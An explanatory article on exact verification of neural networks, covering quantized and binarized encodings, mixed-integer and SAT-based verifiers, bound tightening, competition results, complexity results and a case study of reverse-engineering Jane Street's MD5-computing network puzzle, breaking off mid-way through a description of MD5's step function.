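The paper's list gives the condition for the third row as $u \ge 0$ and $l \le m$, evidently a misprint with $l$ and $u$ swapped. As printed, every interval left over from the first two rows satisfies the condition, including −10 to 80, for which replacing the activation with $x$ could give −10 where the network outputs 0.

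The same intervals determine how many bits each sum needs. A sum between −100 and 300 fits in 10 bits. The earlier encoding's general rule would assign 23 bits to a sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers. A third technique shares work between multiplications and does not depend on bounds. For instance, it computes $6x$ as $3x$ shifted by one bit.

The solver, Boolector, translates formulas about fixed-width binary numbers into clauses for the SAT solver CaDiCaL. It had to decide whether small changes to the pixels could alter the network's answer, for 391 combinations of an image and a maximum change of 1 to 4 steps per pixel. The times count only the questions it settled:

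| Techniques in use | Settled | Total time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 318 | 7.9 h | 1.5 min |
| All but shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h | 1.5 min |
| All but narrower variables | 315 | 5.1 h | 1.0 min |
| All but interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h | 71 min |
| All but simplified activations | 88 | 83.2 h | 57 min |

Nearly all of the gain came from fixing ReLUs as active or inactive. This is probably because a SAT solver working on adders often can't infer that a sum is always positive, so it has to treat the ReLU as undecided unless it is given that fact.

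The earlier encoding, which used none of these techniques, settled 115 questions with the same SAT solver. With interval analysis turned off, leaving only the shared multiplications, the solver settled 107. When narrower variables were added but the full activations were kept, it settled 88. So the two techniques that only made the formula smaller did not help on their own, and may have done some harm.

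Henzinger and colleagues suspect that Boolector's strategy is the reason narrower variables did not help. Boolector first tries a fast local search, which adjusts a trial solution step by step, and translates the problem into clauses only if this fails. Narrower variables and shared multiplications simplify the clauses but create more dependencies between variables, which may hinder the local search. This can only be part of the explanation, because local search can find a counterexample but can never prove that none exists. For every image whose classification is safe, the solver therefore has to go on to the clauses, where narrower variables should have helped. The bits removed by narrowing may take the solver little work anyway, since they are all copies of the sign bit.

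With narrower variables, the solver settled three more questions and took 7.9 hours instead of 5.1. Three hard questions could easily take the additional 2.8 hours, so the longer time doesn't show that narrower variables slowed the solver down.

The combined techniques helped more as the permitted change grew. At one step per pixel, the new encoding settled all 99 questions and the old one settled 92. At four steps, the new encoding settled 54 of 97 and the old one settled 1.

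### One variable per value in an integer program

The idea of one 0/1 variable per value also works outside SAT solving. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, used it to turn quantized networks into integer programs. Their example has a neuron with 6-bit output $y$, which is the rounded and clipped value of

$$z = \frac{9x_1 - 20x_2}{16}.$$

If $x_1$ lies between 6 and 14 and $x_2$ between 0 and 6, then $z$ lies between −4.125 and 7.875, so $y$ lies between 0 and 8. The program has a variable $p_i$ for each value $i$ in this range, and four constraints:

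$$p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_8 = 1$$
$$y = 0\,p_0 + 1\,p_1 + \dots + 8\,p_8$$
$$z < 0.5\,p_0 + 1.5\,p_1 + \dots + 7.5\,p_7 + B\,p_8$$
$$z \ge -B\,p_0 + 0.5\,p_1 + 1.5\,p_2 + \dots + 7.5\,p_8$$

Here $B$ is a very large number. The first constraint selects one value and the second assigns it to $y$. The other two require $z$ to round to that value. For example, if $p_3 = 1$, they require $2.5 \le z < 3.5$. At the two ends of the range, $B$ removes the outer limit, which implements the clipping.

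Interval analysis reduces the number of variables from 64 to nine for this neuron, and from 64 to 19 for the example's other hidden neuron. Each neuron has four constraints with or without it. The weighted sum is not split up in either case, so the program needs no tables or running sums.

QVIP passes these programs to Gurobi. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Henzinger and colleagues' tool on the same questions, with a limit of two hours per question. The older tool settled 315 of the 391 questions about the 6-bit digit classifier, and QVIP settled all of them. On the 315 that both settled, the older tool took 8,555 seconds in total and QVIP took 14 seconds, using a single processor thread.

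Both tools use interval analysis, so the bounds can't explain this difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the many if-then-else constructions in the older encoding and to Gurobi being better suited to the problem.

The comparison also raises a doubt about the earlier experiment. Zhang and colleagues list the network they took from Henzinger and colleagues as having one hidden layer of 64 neurons, without the second layer of 32. The numbers of correctly classified images match the older paper exactly, and the older tool's success rates almost do, so the figures in the table above probably belong to the shallower network. The second layer makes a large difference. On a network that has it, these are the numbers of questions settled:

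| Largest change per pixel | Questions | Older tool | QVIP, one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 21 | 49 |
| 2 | 49 | 3 | 42 |
| 3 | 48 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 49 | 0 | 10 |

To measure the effect of pruning, Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP with and without interval analysis on 100 images, with permitted changes from 1 to 30 steps. Pruning removed many variables and shortened solving times considerably, but less so as the permitted change grew and the intervals widened.

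One might expect the questions to become harder and harder as the intervals widen. They don't. The next table shows the share of questions that QVIP settled within two hours for four networks with 100 hidden neurons each, trained with different numbers of bits:

| Bits | Values per neuron before pruning | Change of 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 96% | 72% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
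| 6 | 64 | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

In the 6-bit row, the questions are hardest when the permitted change is medium-sized. When it is small, the solver can prove that the answer never changes, and when it is very large, counterexamples are so common that the solver soon finds one. In between, the solver gets images for which only a rare combination of changes alters the answer, or for which some combinations come close but none does.

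Comparing the columns gives even stronger evidence that fewer values don't always mean a shorter search. At a change of 10, QVIP settled every question about the network with 1,024 values per neuron, in about a second on average, but only 28% of those about the network with 64. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks with more bits were more robust, so a change of 10 was still far from the point at which their answers start to flip. Finer rounding may also help Gurobi, because the steps of the rounded function then stay closer to a straight line. The table shows that the distance from a borderline case can matter far more than the number of values, but it compares four different networks, so it doesn't show what widening the ranges in one of them would do.

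### Networks whose neurons take two values

In a binarized network, each neuron's output already has the narrowest range it can have without being constant. Only the sums inside each neuron are left to narrow, so these networks show how hard the search can remain even when output ranges are this narrow.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* compared a SAT encoding with an integer program in 2018. On 200 images of digits, with permitted changes of 1, 3 and 5, the SAT solver settled 180, 187 and 191 questions, and the integer program settled 130, 148 and 165. The result for 6-bit networks four years later was the reverse. The solvers and networks were different, but the reversal fits the encodings, since clauses handle two-valued nodes well and become bulky when nodes have dozens of values.

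The paper also tested a search that explicitly rejects many inputs at once. It splits the formula after the network's first block of layers. One solver finds a permitted image and the block's output for it, and another checks whether the rest of the network can turn that output into a wrong answer. If it cannot, the second solver identifies a subset of the block's output bits that is enough to rule out a wrong answer. The first solver then excludes every image that produces those bits. On digits with photographs in the background, this raised the number of settled questions from 107 to 119 for changes of up to 3, and from 104 to 116 for changes of up to 5. On plain digits, it settled slightly fewer questions than the undivided formula did.

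In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the solver and the networks. Their solver, MiniSatCS, treats each neuron as a single constraint, "$y$ is true exactly when at most $b$ of the $n$ inputs are true". It was more than a hundred times as fast this way as when it worked on clauses.

They then trained networks to have small thresholds $b$, for reasons similar to those for narrow ranges. A counter only has to count slightly beyond $b$, so the size of the clause encoding grows with $n$ times $b$. Fewer true inputs are enough to decide that $y$ is false. A small threshold also makes $y$ more predictable. With 20 inputs, about 59% of all input combinations make $y$ true when $b = 10$, but only about 0.13% do when $b = 3$. Bounds can't remove a neuron like the second one, because it isn't constant, but a guess that $y$ is false will nearly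 always be right.

These are the results for a convolutional network for digits, where training penalised thresholds above 5 with increasing strength:

| Penalty | Mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.9% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.4% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 97.0% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.3% |

Each row describes a newly trained network that computes a different function, so some of the speedup, a factor of several hundred thousand, may come from simpler functions rather than smaller thresholds. On a harder set of colour images, the penalty reduced accuracy from 54% to between 35% and 41%.

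Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept the networks fixed and varied only the representation, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Of 960 benchmark questions about binarized networks, they took the 125 whose answer is "no" and gave each solver 500 seconds. CaDiCaL received clauses. RoundingSat, which works on linear inequalities over Boolean variables, received two inequalities per neuron. Their own solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, received each neuron as one constraint. Each solver also had to write out a proof for an independent checker:

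| Solver | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

On questions that both solvers in a comparison solved, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times as fast as CaDiCaL and three times as fast as RoundingSat. Even with two values per neuron, the clause encoding left 48 of the 125 questions unsolved, and the remedy was to stop translating the sums into clauses.

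CryptoMiniSat-BNN was also twice as fast as MiniSatCS on the full set of 960 questions. One difference between the two solvers is in the clauses they learn from conflicts. Suppose a neuron is true when at least six of its eight inputs are true, and the search has made seven inputs true and the output false. MiniSatCS puts all seven inputs into the learnt clause. CryptoMiniSat-BNN puts in only six, which are enough for the contradiction, and leaving out one literal doubles the number of assignments the clause excludes.

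While testing the proof checker, Yang and colleagues found an error in their solver that ordinary tests had not revealed. It caused wrong inferences for neurons whose output was false. Such an error could make a solver answer "no" when a solution exists, and unlike a wrong "yes", that answer can't be checked by running the network.

### How hard quantized verification is

The claim that quantization raises the complexity of verification from NP to PSPACE is based on a proof by Henzinger and colleagues, who concluded that quantization makes verification harder.

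The proof uses very long binary numbers. It starts from statements such as "for every $a$ there is a $b$ that differs from $a$", where $a$ and $b$ are true or false. Deciding whether such statements hold, with any number of alternations between "for every" and "there is", is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The network stores a whole truth table in each number, with one bit per case. In the example above, a constant neuron outputs 01, meaning that $a$ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The input supplies two bits for $b$. The property requires the bitwise XOR of the two numbers to be 11, so the only solution is $b = 10$. With $k$ "for every" variables, the numbers need $2^k$ bits, but the problem description stays short because writing down the width $2^k$ takes only about $k$ digits.

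No real network has such numbers. Alsmann and colleagues worked out which assumptions matter:

| Arithmetic | Linear constraints | Bit-level constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width given separately, exponent size fixed | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

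NEXPTIME is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the rise in complexity to PSPACE to the bit-level properties, but the first row of the table shows that these properties alone are not enough to cause it.

The upper bound for fixed-point numbers comes from a program that reads all the numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. At each step it has to remember only the carries and a few other small quantities, whose size depends on the weights and not on the bit width. It can therefore check numbers with $2^k$ bits in a modest amount of memory. This method does not work for floating-point numbers, because adding two of them means shifting one until their exponents match, which might require remembering exponentially many bits. Whether the general floating-point problem is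 harder than PSPACE remains open.

The networks in the experiments above belong in the first row, so quantization doesn't explain why the early tools for quantized networks lagged behind the others. QVIP's lead over the 2021 tool suggests that much of the gap came from the encodings and solvers.

NP-completeness also limits what narrow ranges can achieve. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, each ReLU can output at most four different values. If we encode this network with exact ranges and require the output to be 1, it follows immediately that every clause neuron must be 1, but the solver still has to decide whether the original 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

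## Networks with real-valued weights

An encoding with one Boolean variable per value needs a short list of values for each node. The weights in an ordinary trained network are fractions, and if the inputs can be any real numbers in some range, the nodes take a continuum of values. Treating the nodes as 32-bit floating-point numbers makes the list finite but far too long. There are more than a billion such numbers between 0 and 1, so a table for adding two nodes with that range would have over $10^{18}$ rows.

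Interval bounds barely shorten these lists because floating-point numbers are denser near zero. For example, narrowing a node's range from 0–1 to 0–0.001 removes only about 8% of its possible values.

Verifiers for such networks therefore use Boolean variables only for the phases of undecided ReLUs. They represent node values as real variables linked by linear equations and inequalities, so the size of the problem does not depend on how many values a node can take.

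### One phase variable per undecided ReLU

Suppose a pre-activation $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and let the phase variable $a$ be 0 or 1. The function $y = \max(0, z)$ then has the same mixed-integer form that gave exact bounds for the equality test:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

As before, $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$ and $a = 1$ forces $y = z$. For example, if the limits are −2 and 2 and $z = 1$, then $a = 0$ would require $y$ to be both 0 and at least 1, so $a$ must be 1 and $y = 1$.

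A mixed-integer solver first lets every $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If some phase variable comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into the cases $a = 0$ and $a = 1$. With fractional $a$, the four inequalities describe the triangle around the ReLU's graph that also served for computing bounds. The triangle is loosest at $z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the linear program allows any $y$ up to $-lu/(u-l)$:

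| True limits of $z$ | Limits in the formula | Largest $y$ allowed at $z = 0$ | Phase variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | needed |
| −1 to 1 | −10 to 10 | 5 | needed |
| −1 to 99 | −1 to 99 | 0.99 | needed |
| −1 to 99 | −99 to 99 | 49.5 | needed |
| 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 | 0 | none |

If a later neuron adds up a hundred ReLUs like the first one, the linear program can overshoot the sum by 50, or by 500 with the loose limits in the second row. The solver can discard a case only when the linear program shows that the wanted output is unreachable, so loose limits lead to more splitting. In the last row the ReLU is always on, so the equation $y = z$ replaces all four inequalities.

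Several early tools used the shortcut in the fourth row, which replaces both limits with one number $M$, the larger of $-l$ and $u$. The encoding is still correct, but here it is fifty times looser at $z = 0$.

### What tighter bounds were worth

Tjeng and colleagues measured the cost of that shortcut in 2017. They computed bounds in two steps, with interval arithmetic first and linear programs only for the neurons that the intervals left undecided. Once a lower limit reaches zero, the formula contains only $y = z$, and a better limit would not improve it. These are mean times for one image of a handwritten digit, on a network with 4,804 ReLUs:

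| | Computing bounds | Solving | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| $M$ in place of $l$ and $u$ | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

Replacing two limits with one made the whole computation about 1,300 times slower.

They also compared networks and found that the total number of ReLUs was a poor predictor of solving time. All the networks in the next table classify digits, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth column shows how many of the nine wrong answers the bounds alone ruled out.

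| Network | ReLUs | Undecided | Ruled out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained on bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained on bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The last two networks have about the same number of undecided ReLUs, but the one with a hundred times as many ReLUs in total took a seventh of the time. The number of undecided ReLUs doesn't fully explain the differences in time either, since the bounds for the slowest network ruled out no wrong answers and left nine comparisons to the solver.

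The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs. The solver took 15 seconds per image on average and ran out of time on 0.31% of them. On the first network in the table, it reached an answer on all 10,000 test images and found a change that caused a misclassification (or an error on the unchanged image) for 438. A standard gradient-based attack had found 411 of these and missed 27.

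### Training for stable ReLUs

If undecided ReLUs cost so much, one can train a network to have fewer of them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for each ReLU with limits $l$ and $u$:

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

When both limits have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. When the signs differ and the limits are far from zero, the penalty is close to 1. The penalty is smooth, so training can use its gradient. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run at every training step. Interval arithmetic may classify a stable ReLU as undecided, but never an undecided one as stable, so the penalty applies to every undecided ReLU.

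Xiao and colleagues had to make the weights sparse before adding it. For a digit classifier trained only to resist attacks, the verifier proved 19 of the first 100 images safe, with a limit of an hour per image. After they penalised large weights and deleted tiny ones, it proved 89% of 10,000 images safe, with a limit of two minutes per image.

The ReLU penalty then made solving 4 to 13 times faster on digits and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With a heavier penalty, one network had 16% as many undecided ReLUs as its counterpart, and the verifier was 65 times faster on it, though its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

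On colour photographs, the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times and the loss of accuracy was greater. For the larger of two permitted changes, the share of images with a proof rose from 7% to 20%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 51% to 40%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust classifier for photographs needs more undecided ReLUs. These comparisons, like those for the penalised thresholds of binarized networks, are between networks that compute different functions, so they measure more than the effect of bounds.

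### SAT search over phases

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) pairs a SAT solver with a solver for another kind of constraint, here linear arithmetic on real numbers. The SAT solver tries phases for the ReLUs, and the arithmetic solver checks whether any input is compatible with them.

The first tools of this kind for neural networks were Planet (Ehlers, 2017) and Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, 2017). Ehlers also introduced the triangle relaxation. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), both tools move the choice between "on" and "off" into the arithmetic part and split it into cases only on demand. This avoids an explosion of combinations in the SAT solver but gives up much of the benefit of clause learning and restarts. Neither tool scaled to large networks. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was 100 to 1,000 times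 faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful change to an image.

Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT to bring clause learning back. Their example has two real inputs, $x_1$ from −1 to 1 and $x_2$ from −2 to 2:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, -\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_2 - h_1 - 1.$$

To prove that $y$ is never positive, NeuralSAT searches for an input with $y > 0$:

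1. Since $h_2$ is at most 2 and $h_1$ at least 0, $y$ is at most 1. This leaves $y > 0$ possible, so the solver guesses that $h_2$ is off.
2. Now $y = -h_1 - 1$, which is at most −1. The guess fails, and the solver learns the clause "$h_2$ is on".
3. Unit propagation turns $h_2$ on, which adds the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. Because $x_1$ is at most 1, $x_2$ is at least 0, and the pre-activation of $h_1$ is at least ½. So $h_1$ is on too, without a guess.
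4. With both phases fixed, $y = \tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - 3$, which is at most −½. No guess remains to be undone, and the proof is complete.

The initial formula contains only clauses that are always true, such as "$h_1$ is on or off", so unit propagation can derive nothing from them. The SAT solver gets all its information about the network from the bounds and linear programs, whereas the direct encoding puts the arithmetic into the clauses from the start.

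Better bounds can make the search unnecessary. In this example, CROWN's lines with a slope of ⅔ for $h_1$ give $y \le 0$ immediately. In larger networks, many phases remain open even after careful bounding. A learnt clause such as "these three neurons are never all on" can then rule out cases throughout the rest of the search. With clause learning and restarts, NeuralSAT solved 53% more problems on one hard benchmark.

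*NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a later version that explores both phases of a neuron in parallel and solves small mixed-integer programs to check whether an undecided neuron is stable. On benchmarks from the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, it settled 2,277 questions, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,280. The smallest of the 340 networks had 200 parameters, and the largest had 68 million.

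The near tie between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT depends on tuning. α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted about ten of its settings for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT ran with the same settings throughout. With default settings, α,β-CROWN settled 61% of the questions about an aircraft collision-avoidance system, down from 100%, and none of the questions about networks that recognise indoor objects, down from 98%.

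### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, and the organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. This table has the top four and a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple:

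| Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

The winner settled 94% of the questions. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits undecided ReLUs. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer form. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is new and combines bounds, mixed-integer programming and case splitting. A team at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

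SuperSimple runs an attack and then CROWN, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones, but it never splits a case. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner and only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks it could not handle, but most of the difficulty evidently lies in proofs that need case distinctions. Another entrant, Agate, used plain interval bounds and split the input range. It managed 254 proofs. (A bug invalidated its counterexamples, which is a separate matter.)

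In 2025 NeuralSAT came second, with 1,430.2 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,566.9 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Both years' reports list the same version of its code. If that entry is accurate, NeuralSAT's drop to fourth place was due to new rivals and new benchmarks rather than a change in the tool.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size is a poor predictor of difficulty here, because some questions about the largest network, an image classifier, allow only a single pixel to change. One of the harder benchmarks uses much smaller image classifiers trained with interval bounds. In preliminary runs with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these six networks, including 14% of those about the hardest one.

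Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, as in the proof of NP-completeness. Since the inputs are now real numbers, a second output has to reject fractions. It can use $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is 0 if $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The organisers know in advance which formulas have a solution, so these networks also expose bugs in the verifiers.

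### Fewer phase variables than undecided ReLUs

All these methods need one binary decision for each undecided ReLU in the worst case. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that half of the decisions in the last hidden layer are unnecessary.

Suppose the output is $y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$, both ReLUs are undecided, and we want the smallest possible $y$. The solver makes $h_1$ as small as it can. The smallest value allowed by the inequalities $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_1 \ge z_1$ is $\max(0, z_1)$, so $h_1$ needs no phase variable. The solver makes $h_2$ as large as it can, so $h_2 $ needs one. For the largest $y$, the roles are reversed, so each neuron needs a phase variable in only one of the two calculations. Xu and colleagues derive this by writing the ReLU as $(z + |z|)/2$ and checking the sign in front of each absolute value.

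The saving applies only to the last hidden layer, because the values of earlier neurons enter the constraints on later ones. The verifier LayerABS gets around this by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last. It computes tight bounds for that layer and passes them on, which leaves fewer ReLUs undecided in later layers.

Xu and colleagues also state that no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables unless P equals NP. This cannot be true of every individual network. In the small network from the introduction, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ always have opposite phases, so $a$ can represent one phase and $1 - a$ the other. SART would use two phase variables to find the largest $2h_1 + h_2$, although one is enough.

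The measured gains are moderate. On a digit classifier with five layers of 50 neurons, the new encoding alone settled 83 of 100 questions, up from 81, and reduced the average time on settled questions from 255 to 200 seconds. LayerABS cut verification time by up to two thirds compared with β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner. The largest test network had nine layers of 200 neurons, which is small by the competition's standards.

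Xu and colleagues credit the standard encoding to Tjeng and colleagues but print it with the single limit $M$, the version that was about 1,300 times slower in the earlier tests. If their baseline also used $M$, a comparison against separate limits could be less favourable to their method.

### Bit-exact floating-point arithmetic

Most of these verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after every operation. This difference affected the competition in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Allowing an output tolerance of one millionth changed the scores, and NeuralSAT's fell from 1,430.2 to 1,360.1. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise a tool that reports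 a proof.

General-purpose software verifiers can analyse the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one answer in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

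Many of the programs call functions such as tanh from C's mathematical library, which the tools do not fully support. Supplying explicit code for those functions hardly helped. The collection has been part of the main software-verification competition since its 2026 edition, and Manino and colleagues report that the tools are improving. For now, a proof about a network of any size nearly always applies to an idealised version that computes with real numbers.

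### Explaining a prediction

The same solvers can explain an individual prediction by finding a set of input features that guarantees it. Fixing those features at their actual values must force the same answer whatever values the other features take. One procedure goes through the features one at a time:

1. Free the next feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
2. Ask the solver whether the prediction can now change.
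3. If it can, fix the feature again. If it cannot, leave it free.

Suppose NeuralSAT's example network assigns an input to class A whenever $y > -2$. The input (1, 2) gives $y = -\tfrac12$, so it belongs to A. If we free $x_1$ and keep $x_2 = 2$, the solver finds (−1, 2), which gives $y = -3.5$ and falls outside A, so $x_1$ has to stay fixed. If we free $x_2$ and keep $x_1 = 1$, $y$ never falls below −1.5. The explanation is therefore "$x_1 = 1$", and $x_2$ is irrelevant to the classification of this input.

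No feature in the final set can be dropped, but a different order might have produced a smaller set. Finding the smallest set requires a search over sets of features. Even the simple procedure needs one query per feature, or 784 for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels.

Bounds can answer some of these queries without a search. With $x_1 = 1$, interval arithmetic gives only $y \ge -2.5$, which is too loose to answer the query. CROWN, using lines with a slope of ⅜ for $h_2$, gives $y \ge -1.75$, which is tight enough. Early queries tend to be the easiest because nearly all features are still fixed and few ReLUs can switch. As more features become free, the input region grows, the bounds loosen and the solver has to do more of the work.

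## A test case: a network that computes the MD5 hash

Jane Street published the network in February 2025, with all its weights, and asked the public what it did. The puzzle page gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and suggested starting with the last two layers. The network outputs 0 for almost every input. Jane Street wasn't sure anyone would solve the puzzle, but in 2026 it published an account of how Alex solved it. He was in his last winter at university and had heard of the puzzle from a roommate who had given up after two nights.

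### Sixteen equality tests

Alex plotted the weights of the last layer and saw that they were all integers arranged in blocks, which showed him that nobody had trained this network. The last layer has 48 inputs, one output and a bias of −15. Its first sixteen weights are 1, the next sixteen are −2 and the last sixteen are 1.

The layer before it has 48 neurons in three groups of sixteen. The groups have identical weights, and their biases differ by 1 from one group to the next, so all three compare the same sixteen bytes with the same sixteen stored numbers. For a byte $v$ and its stored number $t$, the three neurons and the last layer's weights form the equality test described earlier. The result is 1 if $v = t$. It is 0 if $v$ is smaller, because all three neurons are off, and 0 if $v$ is larger, because their weighted outputs cancel.

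The last layer adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15. If $k$ bytes match, this gives $k - 15$, which is 1 when all sixteen match and zero or negative otherwise.

Jane Street gives the output for "vegetable dog" as 0, while *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* gives it as −15. Both can be right, because the last pre-activation is −15 when no byte matches, and a final ReLU turns it into 0. The write-up's program leaves out that ReLU. For about 6 in 100 random inputs, at least one of the sixteen bytes matches by chance and the pre-activation is −14 or higher, so the write-up's statement that every wrong input gives −15 is too strong.

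Jane Street designed the network so that backpropagation from the output would not lead to the answer. In the equality test, if $v$ is more than 1 below $t$, all three neurons are off and have slope zero. If $v$ is more than 1 above $t$, the slopes are 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero. The gradient is therefore zero in both cases and does not show which way to change a byte.

The stored numbers can be read from the biases in the middle group, which are $-t$. The first four are 199, 239, 101 and 35. The model file is the more reliable source for all sixteen, because *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* prints the complete target in two versions. The thirteenth byte is 117 in one and 116 in the other, and a search for the wrong version would find nothing.

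### From the weights to a SAT formula

Alex now knew which sixteen bytes the rest of the network had to produce, but not which input would produce them. He spent hours tracing sub-networks by hand and found no circuit he could interpret. The network has 2,721 linear layers (about 2,500 in the account).

Alex then translated the network into an integer program, with a phase variable for each ReLU, but the solver he ran on it did not finish, so he looked for neurons he could remove. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes only passed on a value. A plain feed-forward network needs many such copies because each neuron takes input only from the layer before it. For example, the last step of MD5 uses characters 37 to 40 of the input, so the network has to carry them through nearly all of its layers. He reduced the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by contracting copies, merging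 duplicates and passing on sums.

The figure of 2 million probably includes more than neurons. The model file holds about 275 million numbers. If all 2,721 layers were equally wide, each would have about 320 neurons, for a total of fewer than 900,000. The integer program also has a phase variable for each ReLU, which would bring the count much closer to 2 million.

The solver did not finish on the smaller program either. After bound propagation had left many nodes at 0–1, Alex switched to a SAT solver and the direct encoding, which used 200,000 variables, or about 2.7 per node if all 75,000 nodes remained. Some nodes could still have had many more values than that. If nine nodes in ten had two values, the other 7,500 would average between eight and nine.

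Jane Street does not say how many clauses there were, which solver Alex used, what range the inputs had, or how he encoded neurons with many inputs. If he used running sums, some of the 200,000 variables represented those sums, so the nodes themselves had fewer than 2.7 values on average. Without these details, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or work out how much the bounds contributed.

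After a day, the solver had reduced the formula from 200,000 variables to 20,000, and it got no further. It could have removed variables without finding their values, because modern solvers also merge variables that are always equal or always opposite. They can also eliminate a variable by combining each clause that contains it with each clause that contains its negation. In Alex's encoding, a node that is 0 or 1 has two variables, "equals 0" and "equals 1". Each is the negation of the other, so the solver can drop one immediately. Much of the tenfold reduction may have only removed redundancy that the encoding had introduced.

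### Why the search stopped

The remaining formula encoded the problem of finding a message with a given MD5 hash. MD5 turns a message of any length into 128 bits. It first pads the message with a marker byte, zeros and an eight-byte length so that the result fills a whole number of 64-byte blocks. The network reads 55 characters so that the longest allowed input, once padded, fits into one block (55 + 1 + 8 = 64).

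MD5 divides the block into sixteen words of 32 bits. Four 32-bit registers, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, start at fixed values, and 64 steps update them. Zaikin (2024), in *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers*, gives the rule for one step, which in equations is

$$B' = B + \mathrm{rot}\big(A + F(B,C,D) + K + M\big), \qquad C' = B, \quad D' = C, \quad A' = D.$$

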